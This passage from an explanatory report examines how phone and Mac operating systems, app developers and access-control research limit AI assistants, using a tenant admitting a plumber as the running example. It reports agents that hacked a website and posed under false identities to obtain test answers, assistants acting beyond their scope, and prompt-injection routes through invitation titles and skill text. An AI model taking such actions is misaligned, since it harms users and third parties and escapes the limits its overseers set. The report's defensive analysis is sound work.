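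In the experiments behind these reports, run in October 2026, the AI testing company Trajectory Labs asked agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon to find test answers that didn't exist. It often told them never to stop or give up, and some had internet access. The agents tried to hack the website of Epoch AI, a research non-profit, and used false identities to ask its staff for answers. Both organisations said that the agents obtained no private data. The experiments show that a model can turn to unapproved means under heavy pressure, even with Google's safeguards on. They can't show how often an assistant would do so when handling an ordinary request, such as letting in a plumber.

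NewCore came closer to ordinary use, because the second employee gave the bot normal work. Its figures come to about three unrequested attempts per account per day, if both bots ran for all five days. But this rate reflects how often one product's scheduled feature ran on two accounts, so it is weak evidence of how often a model breaks a limit during a task.

To measure how often this happens, researchers would have to write down the scope of each ordinary task in advance, give an assistant more access than the task needed, and use a log the assistant doesn't control to count actions outside that scope. They would also need many tasks. If an assistant completes *n* independent tasks without overreach, the 95% upper confidence limit on its overreach rate is roughly 3/*n*. That limit is about 3% after 100 such tasks, and lowering it to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000.

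Even 3,000 tasks would be misleading if they were all too simple. Yue had used the same instructions on a small practice inbox for weeks without trouble. If compaction caused the deletions, more trials on that inbox wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the inbox never held enough email to trigger compaction. A realistic trial for the tenant's assistant would need a calendar with years of entries, several connected devices and tasks that last for days.

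## What can the phone's operating system block?

An operating system can enforce a limit regardless of why the assistant tries to cross it. If the phone gives the tenant's assistant no access to her lock app, no stranger's message, lost instruction or model mistake can make the assistant open it. But an assistant needs some access to be useful, and certain permissions remove most of the protection at once.

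### How a phone keeps apps apart

Android and iOS run each app in a sandbox, an enforced boundary that limits which files, apps, devices and networks the app can reach. Android gives every app its own user ID. When an app tries to open a file, the kernel (the core of the operating system) checks whether that ID has access to it. iOS gives each app a private folder and confines the app to it. On either phone, the assistant can't open the file where the lock app keeps its login token, or the encrypted calendar's database. No wording in a message can change this, because the kernel decides using only IDs and rules.

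Permissions allow limited exceptions to these boundaries. To read the tenant's appointments, the assistant sends a request to the system's calendar service. The kernel identifies the requesting app to the service, which checks whether the tenant gave that app the calendar permission and, if so, returns the entries. The assistant can't pose as another app, but the service has no information about the purpose of the request, so it returns the same entries whether the assistant is answering the tenant's question about Thursday or following instructions in a stranger's message.

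Macs started with weaker boundaries, since a program could traditionally read most of what its user could. Since macOS 10.15, Apple has required the user's consent for access to folders such as Documents and Downloads. According to *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*, macOS 27 no longer prompts the user when an app tries to read another developer's app data. It blocks the access by default, and the user has to allow it in the settings. In *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, Tsai relays a finding that macOS 27 also protects the data folders of some apps that don't run in a sandbox, including Firefox. Apple chose these apps, so other developers can't count on this protection.

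### Permissions that reach every app

Most permissions cover one kind of data, such as the calendar or the phone's location, but notification access, the accessibility permission and screen capture each cover a channel that all apps share.

The tenant grants such a permission to one app, but it affects all the others. The developers of her calendar and lock apps have no say, and she would have to consider every app on her phone to know what she was agreeing to. An assistant with the accessibility permission can also get around narrower refusals. If she denies it the calendar permission, it can still open the calendar app and read the screen. Apple says Macs require the user's permission for accessibility and automation because apps could otherwise use them to circumvent other protections. Signal warns that agents can use accessibility permissions "as a skeleton key", according to Engadget's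 *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stymie AI agents*.

iOS doesn't offer other companies' apps a general permission to read notifications or to operate other apps. This probably explains why Muse failed to read Signal messages on an iPhone in the Reuters tests.

Android has begun to restrict these channels. Since Android 15, most apps with notification access can't read notifications that seem to contain one-time login codes. Android doesn't hide calendar reminders this way, but the change shows that it can display a notification to the user while withholding the text from other apps. Since Android 14, developers can also mark part of an app's screen as sensitive, so that only accessibility services that declare themselves tools for people with disabilities can read or press it. A lock manufacturer could protect its unlock button this way without hiding it from a blind resident's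 screen reader. This protection depends largely on services making honest declarations. Google's app store can check them, but a phone can't do so for apps installed from elsewhere.

### Reading the screen or calling a function

An assistant can call a function that an app's developer has declared, instead of reading the screen. Apple's system for this is App Intents, and Android's is AppFunctions. The developer writes each function to do one thing, such as finding the next appointment, and describes what information it needs and what it returns. The operating system keeps a list of these functions, and the assistant chooses from it.

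An assistant that reads the tenant's calendar from the screen sees the clinic's appointment next to the plumber's, whereas a function in the calendar app could return only the time of one entry. In the lock app, a button press by an assistant with the accessibility permission can look like the tenant's own. If the assistant calls a function instead, the developer can apply stricter rules to that call.

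Functions have weaknesses too. A developer could write one that returns the whole calendar. A stranger can also put an instruction to the model in the title of an invitation, and it can reach the model through either a function or a screenshot. Even a safe function for reading the calendar doesn't stop an assistant from pressing the app's buttons if it still has access to them.

Assistants don't have equal access to these functions. Siri can call an app's App Intents, but another company's assistant can't call them directly. When Google introduced AppFunctions with Android 16, it reserved the permission to call other apps' functions for privileged system apps. A built-in assistant can therefore call an app's functions directly, while a competitor may have to rely on connectors or ask for permission to read the screen. Built-in assistants can still do harm. Writing for the Electronic Frontier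 Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Klosowski (2026) notes in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* that Apple and Google have both added screen reading to their own assistants. Apple calls its feature Onscreen Awareness, and Google's is Intelligent Screen Context.

Developers can also require proof that the user is present. There are several ways to do this, and they don't all require the same proof.

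| Mechanism | Where | What the developer can require |
|---|---|---|
| App Intents | iPhone | No authentication, an authenticated user, or authentication on the device that carries out the action |
| AppFunctions | Android | Whatever the app's own code checks, such as an unlocked phone or a new fingerprint scan |
| Smart-home controls in the system panel | Android 13 and later | An unlocked phone, set separately for each control and required by default |
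| A key in the phone's secure hardware | Both | A fresh fingerprint, face scan or PIN each time an app uses the key |

Fresh authentication requires the tenant's fingerprint, face or PIN at the moment of the action, while an unlocked phone shows only that she has been using it.

The hardware key gives the strongest protection. Suppose the lock company accepts an unlocking command only if the phone has signed it with a key that needs a fresh fingerprint. An assistant could press the button in the lock app, but the secure hardware wouldn't sign the command until the tenant touched the sensor. But the lock company would have to require that signature for every unlocking command. If it also accepted a login token from a smart-home platform, the assistant could unlock the door through that platform without a fingerprint.

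### A locked phone that sent messages

*This Android lock screen bug lets anyone text using Gemini* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that in July 2026, a flaw let anyone holding a locked Android phone send texts and WhatsApp messages through Gemini without the PIN. Gemini was another confused deputy. It had legitimate authority to send messages for the phone's owner, and this time an attacker holding the phone could use that authority.

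An assistant on a lock screen has to do some things without a PIN, such as setting a timer. If the assistant decides which requests need an unlocked phone, its developers must put the check on every path to every action. A spoken request, a typed one and a follow-up question may each take a different path, and a single missing check is enough to let a request bypass the lock. The check is safer in the component that carries out the action. If a messaging function checks with the operating system whether the phone is locked, it won't send a message from a locked phone, however the request reached the assistant.

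The tenant's lock app should likewise check with the operating system whether the phone is locked, rather than rely on the assistant for this. When the assistant's servers send a command to the lock company's servers, the exchange doesn't include the phone's lock state. The lock company would need proof of it from the phone, such as a signature from a hardware key.

### Apple's changes to the Mac

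Apple's November 2026 changes apply to Macs, but they are relevant to phones because they show what happens when a company tries to narrow a broad permission that many programs already depend on.

In macOS 27.2, a single permission called Device Control and Data Access let an app send email, edit contacts, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any other app, according to *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026). A test version of macOS 27.3 splits this permission into Accessibility, for assistive tools, and System & App Protection Override, for programs that automate other apps, such as AI assistants.

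In macOS 27.3, the user can choose which apps an automation program may control, such as Mail but not Messages (IBTimes Australia, *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents*). For each of those apps, she can have the program ask every time or always allow it (Mynavi News, *Apple、フルディスクアクセスなどMacの権限設定を細分化 AIエージェント普及で*, 2026). Some programs that ask for Full Disk Access can now be given access to only particular folders. An indicator in the menu bar shows when one app is controlling another.

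Choosing which apps the assistant can use is the most valuable part for someone in the tenant's position. On a Mac, she could let an assistant operate her browser but keep it out of her calendar app. This limit holds even when the model makes a mistake, whereas a warning only helps if she reads and understands it. However, the limit doesn't separate good actions from bad ones inside an app she has allowed, so if she allowed Mail, a prompt injection could still misuse it.

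Permissions that users granted earlier remain valid, according to Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026). If a user gave Muse broad access in September, Muse keeps it until she changes the setting. The Korea Times' *Signal restricts screenshots to block AI agents from reading messages*, a Reuters report, says that Apple's update effectively closed the route Muse had used to read Signal on a Mac, but that the new override permission offers similar abilities with more warnings. Because earlier permissions remain valid, the update presumably closed that route only for new grants.

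Mac developers have objected to the burden of these restrictions. Window managers and keyboard tools such as Rectangle and Alfred need the same kind of permission as an AI assistant, and granting it now takes nine clicks, according to the German site ifun's *macOS 27.3*. The article cites the developer Wojciech Kulik, who argues that Apple's warnings mix what the permission grants with what a malicious program might achieve. The warnings mention personal files and banking sites, although the permission gives no direct access to protected files and doesn't allow screen recording.

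Kulik is right about the permission itself, but the warning is less misleading for an assistant than for a window manager. Tsai (2026) found in *System & App Protection Override* that the permission doesn't seem to include Full Disk Access, though a program could reach some of the same data by controlling other apps. An assistant that can operate Mail can read messages without access to the file where Mail stores them. Showing the same warning for both kinds of program may teach users to click through it.

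Some users want fewer prompts for a different reason. Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, complained that he couldn't leave an assistant working unattended on a Mac that held no data to protect. On such a machine, the prompts interrupt work with almost no benefit. Apple has nonetheless moved toward stricter enforcement. According to TecnoAndroid's *macOS 27.3 beta 3 pubblica*, the third test version removed some options for switching off the new protections, and the final release was expected in December.

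### How Signal blocks screenshots

Signal couldn't wait for such changes on every system, so it announced its own phone restrictions on 20 November 2026. It had to use a different method on each platform because the systems give app developers different tools.

| Platform | What Signal does | Cost to the user | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| iOS 27 | Blocks screenshots and screen recordings by default and hides the app in the App Switcher | She must pause or switch off the protection to take a screenshot | Copies of messages in files on the device |
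| Android | Turns on its "Screen security" setting when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen | The setting then blocks her own screenshots too | Phones on which Signal can't detect the assistant, and notifications |
| Windows 11 | Marks its window as copy-protected, which keeps it out of screenshots | Screen readers and magnifiers may stop working properly | Other people's devices |
| macOS 27 | Advises users to add Signal to Siri's list of excluded apps | She has to find the setting herself | Other companies' assistants |

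TechRadar's *Signal can now block AI agents out of your private chats* reports that iPhone users can pause the block for ten minutes or turn it off. When Pogorelec took a screenshot with the protection on, the image showed only Signal's logo on a white background.

Signal chose detection on Android because the operating system varies between manufacturers. On many phones, an app that has disabled screenshots can't reliably tell when somebody tries to take one. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Signal thought blocking all screenshots would be too disruptive for users. Detection works only where Signal can recognise an assistant, so some phones are left unprotected.

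Since May 2025, Signal has blocked screenshots of its Windows app using a technology made for films. It flags its window as copy-protected content, and Windows leaves the window out of every capture, including those by Recall, a Microsoft feature that takes regular screenshots and makes their text searchable (Help Net Security, *Signal blocks Microsoft Recall from screenshotting conversations*, 2025). On Macs, the protections against continuous screen recording don't stop single screenshots, and Apple's newer tools work only for streaming and other copy-protected media.

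The phone restrictions apply only to the screen, so they wouldn't have stopped Muse on the Android phone in the Reuters tests, where it took the messages from notifications. A Signal user can prevent this by setting notifications to show no message text, but then has to open the app to read a friend's message. An encrypted calendar could likewise block screenshots and hide the titles in its reminders, but the tenant would then have to unlock her phone to see where she should be.

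Signal can't ensure that everyone in a conversation keeps its protection on, and a person who switches it off may never tell the others. According to It's FOSS's *Signal Takes a Radical Step to Block Gemini and Siri*, an assistant reading any participant's screen can potentially expose everyone in the chat.

### Should an app be able to opt out?

Signal wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to provide a documented way for an app to refuse AI access to its screen, files, notifications and programming interfaces. According to Realtid's *Signal stänger ute Siri och Gemini*, it also wants better documentation of how assistants collect and process data, and tools to stop other companies' agents from using accessibility permissions. Signal is asking for better documentation because its developers spent months investigating Android and iOS to learn what happened to their app's data.

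Microsoft set a precedent by excluding private browsing windows from Recall by default, and Signal argued in 2025 that private messages deserve at least the same caution. Apple took a partial step in iOS 27.2 by adding a list of apps that its Siri AI may not read. But users control the list, so it protects only those who know about it. According to Realtid, EFF welcomed the list but found Google's equivalent controls hard to understand.

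The best argument for letting developers set the default is that it would protect people who can't protect themselves. When the tenant's colleague invites her to a meeting about his sick leave, he can't change the settings on her phone, but her calendar's developer could hide the entry from assistants on every guest's phone. A lock manufacturer could likewise stop assistants from pressing its unlock button, so customers wouldn't each have to find a setting.

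Blocking assistants from reading the screen could also hinder people who use assistive tools. A screen reader needs the same text that Signal wants to hide from an assistant, and Signal admits that its block on Windows may interfere with such software. Android's label for sensitive parts of a screen partly solves this, because it separates tools for disabled people from other programs. But an AI assistant can also be an assistive tool. A blind tenant may prefer one that describes the screen and presses buttons for her, and an opt-out that blocks all AI would prevent her from using it.

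On a Mac, Apple decides which programs count as assistive. Developers of assistive and backup programs can apply to Apple for an entitlement, a special right to keep the old behaviour for new installations. Apple also makes an assistant that competes with the programs it restricts. The macOS version that adds nine clicks for other automation programs also gives Siri AI more actions in Calendar and Messages and lets it manage files, according to TecnoAndroid. ifun reports that some observers see the Mac warnings as a defence against popular competitors.

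That suspicion isn't evidence of Apple's motive, and reports about Muse gave Apple an ordinary security reason to act. Still, a permission system that restricts only other companies' assistants would leave the tenant exposed to the built-in one and give her fewer alternatives to it. Signal's proposal is better on this point because it would apply to Siri and Gemini as well as Muse.

A developer's right to opt out could also work against users. A shop might use it to stop an assistant from comparing prices, or a calendar company might allow only its own paid assistant to read entries. Letting users override the opt-out would keep companies from deciding what people may do with text on their own phones, but it would also let one participant expose a whole group again.

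A default block that users can override for each app seems the better compromise. It would have protected the Meta employee who didn't know that Muse could read her notifications, and a blind tenant could still switch on the assistant she needs. It wouldn't protect a colleague's message from someone who overrides the block, but that person could read the message aloud to an assistant anyway.

### What a cloud virtual machine isolates

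Some companies run the assistant on a server instead of the phone, as Meta does with Muse's virtual machines. Software on the server gives each machine its own memory and storage, so a program in one can't ordinarily reach another. If a web page tricks the agent into running harmful code, that code can't open files on the tenant's phone or interfere with another user's agent. Meta could delete the damaged machine and start a clean one.

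This isolation doesn't protect the services the assistant is connected to. If the tenant has connected her lock, the assistant can send an unlock request with a valid login token from inside the virtual machine. The operator can restrict which internet addresses the machine may contact, but it has to allow the lock company's address for the connection to work, so even a perfect sandbox wouldn't stop the assistant from unlocking the door.

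Deleting the virtual machine afterwards doesn't lock the door again or recall an email. Only the service that accepts the token can limit what the token does, for instance by rejecting unlock requests outside certain hours. The virtual machine also can't control what the assistant's app collects on the phone. If the app has notification access, it can copy a reminder about the clinic and send it into the virtual machine.

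### Sandboxing add-on skills

Users can extend some assistants with skills, packages of written instructions that may include programs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports that marketplaces for OpenClaw and similar assistants offered more than a million skills by May 2026. In February 2026, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious ones.

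Pirch and colleagues compare an assistant to an operating system. The model is like an untrusted user, and its tools are like system calls, which programs use to request services from the kernel. The software around the model should act as the kernel. On this view, a skill is like an installed program, and a sandbox can confine it much as a phone confines an app.

The comparison works well for the programs in a skill, because a sandbox can limit them to one folder and give them no network connection or login tokens. The comparison works less well for the instructions, which the model reads together with the user's request. The model usually reads the skill's description and chooses which tools to call instead of running a fixed sequence of steps, so the same skill can lead to different actions in different conversations.

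If the tenant installed a skill for sorting repair bills, its text could contain an instruction for the model to unlock the door. Even if the skill's own programs were perfectly confined, the unlocking request would come from the assistant, which has the token. To prevent this, the software around the model would have to withdraw the lock tool while the skill is in use.

The researchers examined four assistants with different designs: OpenClaw, the security-focused IronClaw, the deliberately small Nanobot, and NemoClaw, which wraps an existing assistant in a sandbox. All four put trusted and untrusted text into the same model input and enforced file restrictions at the same privilege level as the code that handled incoming data. An attacker who took control of that code might therefore be able to get around the restrictions. On a phone, the kernel enforces an app's file limits from outside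 the app, so taking over the app doesn't remove them.

These four assistants run on computers that their users control, while phones restrict the installation of new programs more tightly. The weakness in the instructions carries over to phones more easily because the instructions are only text. Apple's test version of macOS 27.3 lets developers write Siri integrations as instructions in Markdown, a simple text format, so that Siri can coordinate steps across different apps. Whether a badly written integration could reach a lock or a calendar will depend on which functions Apple lets Siri call while following it.

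## How narrow can the assistant's permissions be made?

An operating system can allow or block the assistant's access to the tenant's lock app, but it has no setting that lets the assistant open one door, once, at three o'clock. A limit this narrow has to come from a written policy. Because the model can be misled, a component outside it, called a reference monitor, has to enforce the policy by checking every requested action and allowing or refusing it.

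### The parts of a permission

A permission that software can check has five parts:

- the holder, such as the tenant's assistant while it works on the plumber's visit;
- the action, such as unlocking a door but not adding a door code;
- the resource, such as the front door of her flat;
- the conditions at the time of the action, such as the doorbell having just rung;
- the expiry, after which the permission lapses even if nobody remembers to remove it.

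If a policy leaves out one of these parts, it doesn't limit the permission in that respect. Matt Robb's "always allow" setting had no expiry, so it still applied when Muse sent his address to a buyer.

The tenant can't give her assistant more authority than she has. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, define a task grant as part of the user's authority, which she delegates to an agent under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy. An action should therefore pass only if it belongs to three sets at once. Let *U* be everything the user has a right to do, *O* everything the resource's owner lets a program do for her, and *T* everything she has granted for this task. Then

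permitted actions = *U* ∩ *O* ∩ *T*.

Checking every set can limit the harm from a mistake in one of them. If the tenant carelessly tells her assistant that it may open any door she can open, *T* includes the office, but her employer's policy still keeps it out of *O*. An assistant could cancel a stranger's gym reservation because the gym's booking system failed to check *U*.

### What calendar permissions reveal

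Few services offer permissions with all five parts. An app usually reaches an online calendar through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Google calls the permissions for its calendar API "scopes", and Google's *CalendarScopes* lists seventeen. A scope determines what an app can do with its token, which may be much more than the user meant to allow.

The table compares some of these with the Microsoft permission that *Calendars.ReadBasic* describes and with the two kinds of iPhone access that MacRumors' *Control which apps have calendar access* explains.

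| Permission | What the app can see | What the app can change |
|---|---|---|
| Google, free/busy | When the user is busy | Nothing |
| Google, app-created calendars | Events on calendars the app has made | Events on those calendars |
| Google, read events | Events on all her calendars | Nothing |
| Google, owned events | Events on calendars she owns | Events on those calendars |
| Google, full access | Every calendar she can access | Everything, including sharing and permanent deletion |
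| Microsoft, basic reading | Events without their body text, attachments and extensions | Nothing |
| Apple, add events only | Nothing | It can add events |
| Apple, full access | Events with location, guests, attachments and notes | It can add, edit and delete events |

Free/busy access reveals the least of the options that let an assistant check whether the tenant is available. According to Google's *Freebusy*, the app specifies which calendars and what period to check, and receives the start and end of each busy stretch. For the morning of the medical appointment, the response would show only that an hour is taken. However, it lists each calendar separately, so if she keeps private appointments on their own calendar, it would also reveal that this one is private.

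The same request works with Google's broader read-only and full-access scopes. An assistant that requests only busy times may therefore hold a token that could delete the calendar. Its requests look the same under each scope, so the tenant has to check which one she granted.

None of the seventeen scopes is limited to a particular day or event. Even if the assistant asks only about this afternoon, its token would also give it access to next month's events. The scope for app-created calendars partly avoids this by giving the assistant its own calendar. The assistant could manage the plumber's visit there without seeing the tenant's other appointments, but it couldn't tell whether the visit clashed with them.

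Microsoft's calendar seems to lack an equally narrow option. An older Microsoft guide, *Get free/busy schedule of Outlook calendar users and resources*, names a permission to read calendars as the minimum for a free/busy request. *Microsoft Graph get schedule*, a guide from the calendar software company Nylas, cites Microsoft's reference for a lower minimum, the basic reading permission in the table. Even that permission presumably includes event titles, so an app that needed only the times could receive the word "oncology".

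An app with the iPhone's add-only permission can't find out which calendars the tenant has, because Apple shows it a single virtual calendar with no events.

### A policy for one door and one visit

The tenant wants her assistant to let the plumber in at about three. Suppose she also wants it to suggest another time to her if he doesn't arrive, so it needs to know when she is busy that afternoon. The following policy covers both. The holder of every permission is her assistant, working on this task, and it may not pass any of them on.

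| Rule | Action | Resource | Conditions | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receive a signal when someone rings | Her doorbell | From 14:55 | 15:20 |
| 2 | Unlock | The front door of her flat | From 14:55, after a ring, once | First opening or 15:20 |
| 3 | Check whether the door is locked | The front door of her flat | From 14:55 | 16:00 |
| 4 | Read busy times | Her calendar | Only for today, 15:00 to 18:00 | 16:00 |

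The monitor refuses everything else. No rule lets the assistant read messages, so text that a stranger sends in a message can't reach it during this task.

Suppose the assistant then makes five requests, and the tenant's lease allows her to admit visitors to her flat.

| Request | Her rights | Owner's policy | Task's grant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock her front door at 15:04, after a ring | Allow | Allows | Rule 2 allows | Allowed |
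| Unlock it again at 15:12, when the plumber returns from his van | Allow | Allows | Rule 2 has expired | Refused |
| Create a door code for him | Allow | Allows | No rule covers codes | Refused |
| Open her office | Allow, with her own badge | Forbids use by a program | No rule covers the office | Refused |
| Read the title of tomorrow's medical appointment | Allow | Allows, since the calendar is hers | Rule 4 covers only busy times, and only today | Refused |

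The refusal at 15:12 leaves the plumber locked out. The tenant could have allowed two openings, but then someone else could have used the second. Narrower permissions usually mean more interruptions, and how many openings to allow depends on what the door protects.

Rule 4 also needs software that can work out busy times without showing the assistant any event titles. Google's server can do this for a Google calendar. For an encrypted calendar, the app on the tenant's phone would need a function that returns only the busy times.

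### Passing a capability on, and taking it back

The lock company could issue rule 2 as a capability, the unforgeable token that Hardy proposed. Assistants often divide a task among several agents, so the token should only get weaker as one agent passes it to another, which is called attenuation. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that does this with tokens called macaroons.

A macaroon carries a list of conditions and a signature that depends on all of them. The lock company starts with a secret key *k* and a description of the token, *d*. It combines them with a keyed hash function *H*, which produces a short string that nobody can feasibly compute without the key or use to recover it:

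*s*₀ = *H*(*k*, *d*).

To add a condition *c*₁, such as "front door only", the holder uses the old signature as the key for the new one:

*s*₁ = *H*(*s*₀, *c*₁).

Adding a second condition *c*₂, such as "before 15:20", produces a new signature *s*₂ = *H*(*s*₁, *c*₂). The next agent receives the description, both conditions and *s*₂, but not the earlier signatures. It can add a third condition but can't remove the second, because that would require *s*₁, which can't feasibly be computed from *s*₂. When the lock company receives the token, it recomputes the whole chain from *k*, compares the result with the token's signature and checks that every condition holds.

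An agent can't widen the permissions in a macaroon it receives, but this doesn't help if the first token was too broad. Anyone who copies a simple macaroon can also use it, so the company should require proof that the sender is the intended holder. The token doesn't change when somebody uses it, so to limit it to one use, the company's server has to record that the door was opened.

Zhou and Zhang use purchases to show how such limits can fail. Two agents that are each allowed to buy one item can together buy two without either exceeding its limit. Likewise, two agents that are each allowed to open a door once could together open it twice. To prevent this, the lock company's server must check that a permitted opening remains and reserve it in one indivisible step, so that a second agent can't claim it in between.

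A lost reply causes a similar problem. If the assistant sends a request to unlock the door and gets no reply, the door may have opened anyway, and a second attempt could open it again after the plumber has gone in. If both attempts carry the same identifier, the server can recognise the repeat and ignore it. But Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may change its plan after a timeout and try another tool. If it asked to create a door code instead, that request would have a new identifier, and only the policy's default refusal would stop it.

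The tenant may also change her mind. The simplest way to revoke access is to give tokens a short expiry, so that even a lost token soon stops working. To revoke access faster, the server can check a list of cancelled tokens at every use. An intermediary can also hold the service's login. MiniScope, one of the systems in the survey, sends requests for the agent without showing it the reusable login, and cancels the session tokens when the user withdraws the authorisation behind them.

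If the tenant revokes permission at 15:03, the effect depends on how far the assistant has got. The server can refuse a request that arrives later. If the assistant has already sent one, she can stop it only if the lock company supports cancellation. If the door has opened, it is too late. Her flatmate may also have given the assistant access. VERA, another system in the survey, tracks each chain of permission separately, and a shared agent stays accessible as long as one valid chain remains, so she would have to ask her flatmate to withdraw permission too.

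### One set of permissions for apps and web pages

Zhou and Zhang sort research from 2024 to 2026 into four families by what each method does. The first writes the policy or derives it from a request. The second establishes who is acting and carries limits from one agent to the next, as macaroons do. The third checks each action, and the fourth controls where data may go after an agent has read it.

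*AC4A* is one of the systems that check actions. Sharma and Grossman (2026) built it at the University of Washington because an agent that had to create one calendar event usually received access to the whole calendar. Each permission in *AC4A* pairs an action with a resource. Resources form a tree, like folders on a computer, so permission to read June 2026 covers every day in June but not July. Each application's developer defines the tree and the actions.

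When an agent calls an API, AC4A decides in four steps:

1. It intercepts the call before it reaches the application.
2. A function from the application's developer translates the call into the permissions it needs. A request for events from 1 January to 15 February might need read permission for both months.
3. AC4A subtracts each permission that the user has granted from this list. If she has granted January, February remains.
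4. If nothing remains, the call goes through. Otherwise the agent gets an error, and the user can see which part was missing.

The developer can round up, as in this example, without letting the agent see anything the user hasn't granted. But if the developer rounded down and the function reported that the call needed only January, AC4A would allow the call, and the agent would also read half of February without permission. AC4A cannot detect such a mistake.

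Some agents click through a web page as a person would, instead of using an API. For these agents, a configuration file links parts of the page to permissions, and AC4A puts a dark box over any part the agent lacks permission to use before the agent sees the page. This way, the same permission applies to the API and the web page. An agent with permission to read the June calendar can see June's appointments on the page, but not the button that saves a new one.

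The API and web page routes have different defaults. Sharma and Grossman advise developers to require broad permissions for API calls that their function doesn't recognise, which blocks most of them. On a web page, any part the file doesn't mention stays visible. This makes headings and menus usable without much work, but it reverses the rule that access should be off unless someone switches it on. If the calendar company redesigned its page and the file no longer matched, the medical appointment could become visible.

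The assistant sometimes needs broader permission to act through an app's interface than through its API. In the published configuration for Microsoft's Outlook calendar, the "New event" button requires permission to create events in any year, presumably because the page doesn't yet show which date the user will choose. Permission to create an event on 29 June would be enough for the API but wouldn't uncover the button.

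The evaluation consists of two demonstrations. In one, an agent could play noughts and crosses but needed permission to view or delete the record of past games. In the other, an agent used a calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. Permission to read June's events did not let it read July's or add an event in June. It could search for flights but could not book one until the user allowed that booking. Booking a flight did not give it access to the user's credit card.

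Sharma and Grossman triggered many of the forbidden requests by hand. The demonstrations show that the mechanism works in these cases. They don't measure how often it blocks legitimate work or how much it slows an agent down, and they don't test whether an attacker could get around it.

As it stands, AC4A also couldn't fully express the plumber policy, because its permissions have no conditions and last until someone removes them. In the paper's example, a developer would have to define purchases under $200 as a separate resource from other purchases. A lock company could easily define "unlock the front door", but "once, after a ring, before 15:20" would need additional software. The calendar's developer could define reading busy times as a separate action from reading events.

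Overlapping permissions leave another gap. If the tenant grants the assistant access to October and later to the whole year, it can still access October after she removes the October permission. The system warns about redundancy only when the broader permission came first, so she would get no warning here and could believe she had revoked that access.

### Can software choose the permissions?

Few people would write a four-row policy to let in a plumber, but AC4A can use a language model to turn a sentence into permissions or infer them from the agent's task. In its safer setting, the user reviews those permissions. In a setting called YOLO, the system grants whatever the agent turns out to need, which Sharma and Grossman say isn't secure.

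*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measures how well software can choose permissions in advance. The proposed system grants a permission only if three checks agree. The first is a fixed limit on what each department's staff may ever use. The second is a classifier that reads the task and predicts which permissions it needs. The third is a set of rules that removes dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and sending web requests, unless company policy allows that department to combine them.

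Noyan used 600 invented tasks at an invented company with six departments. Each task had a label listing which of fifteen permissions it needed. Noyan used 500 tasks for training and 100 for testing, and compared three classifiers: a simple statistical method based on word frequencies, the commercial model Claude Haiku 4.5 with six examples in its instructions, and RoBERTa-large, a much smaller language model that Noyan trained for this purpose and that can run on a company's own machines.

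| Result on the 100 test tasks | Word frequencies | Claude Haiku 4.5 | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one unnecessary permission | 33% | 42% | 23% |
| Tasks missing at least one necessary permission | 43% | 11% | 21% |
| Precision, averaged over permissions | 0.765 | 0.842 | 0.897 |

Precision is the share of granted permissions that the task needed. Haiku left fewer tasks without a permission they needed than RoBERTa did, but it granted more unnecessary ones. The better choice depends on whether an interrupted task or an unnecessary permission would harm the company more.

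Before the experiments, Noyan set two requirements for practical use: fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a necessary permission, and average precision had to be at least 0.90. No configuration met both. With stricter thresholds, RoBERTa reached a precision of 0.915 but left 21% of tasks without a necessary permission. A variant that used a fixed list of approved recipients for external email raised precision to 0.940 and reduced that share to 18%.

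The paper's most impressive figure is an 84.4% reduction in "attack surface". This measure counts the permissions the system withheld, with more weight on riskier ones. The department limits alone achieved 27.9%. But the comparison is with an agent that holds all fifteen permissions for every task, and withholding a necessary permission improves the score just as withholding an unnecessary one does, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. At the setting that produced the 84.4% reduction, 23% of tasks lacked a permission they needed.

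The department limits added almost nothing once the classifier was in place. They removed a permission in two test tasks, and both tasks needed it. The rules against dangerous combinations added nothing. These extra checks can still be useful, because every test task was legitimate and a backstop matters when another layer fails. With the classifier switched off, the combination rules reduced the weighted permissions of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but they also blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Most of the blocked tasks would have used only one half of the forbidden pair. Noyan therefore suggests applying these rules when the agent tries to use the second half, but has not tested this.

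These results generalise poorly to a home. The training and test tasks came from the same six departments, so the classifier may have learned their habits. With only 100 test tasks, the true rate behind the 21% shortfall could be anywhere from about 14% to 30%. No agent carried out the tasks, and nobody attacked the system, though a misleading task description could make the classifier grant too many permissions. An independent expert who relabelled the tasks agreed almost perfectly with the original labels, so the tasks were probably also clearer than most spoken requests.

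"Let the plumber in at three" is less clear because it doesn't mention the shared street door or a second trip to the van. A better classifier can't determine what the tenant hasn't decided, so the system must choose the narrower meaning or ask her. Users could settle some of these questions by writing policies in advance.

### When the plan changes

An assistant often discovers what it needs only after it has started. If nobody has rung by 15:20, rule 2 lapses, and the assistant can use the busy times to suggest 17:00 to the tenant. If she agrees, she has to grant a new opening, because the assistant can't extend the old one itself, however sensible the new plan is.

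Suppose she had also let it read the plumber's messages, and he wrote that he would come at five. Zhou and Zhang would let the assistant use the message as evidence of his plans, but not as authority to change what it may do. In their example, a user allows an agent to send a report to Alice. The agent may use a company directory to identify her, but a document containing a request to send Bob a copy can't add him to the permitted recipients. To apply this distinction, the system has to track where each piece of information came from.

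Zhou and Zhang also argue that least privilege should begin before the assistant has settled on a plan. Let *G* be the permissions the user has granted, and *A*(π) the permissions that a plan π needs. Among the plans that would do the job well enough, the assistant should look for one where

*A*(π) ⊆ *G*,

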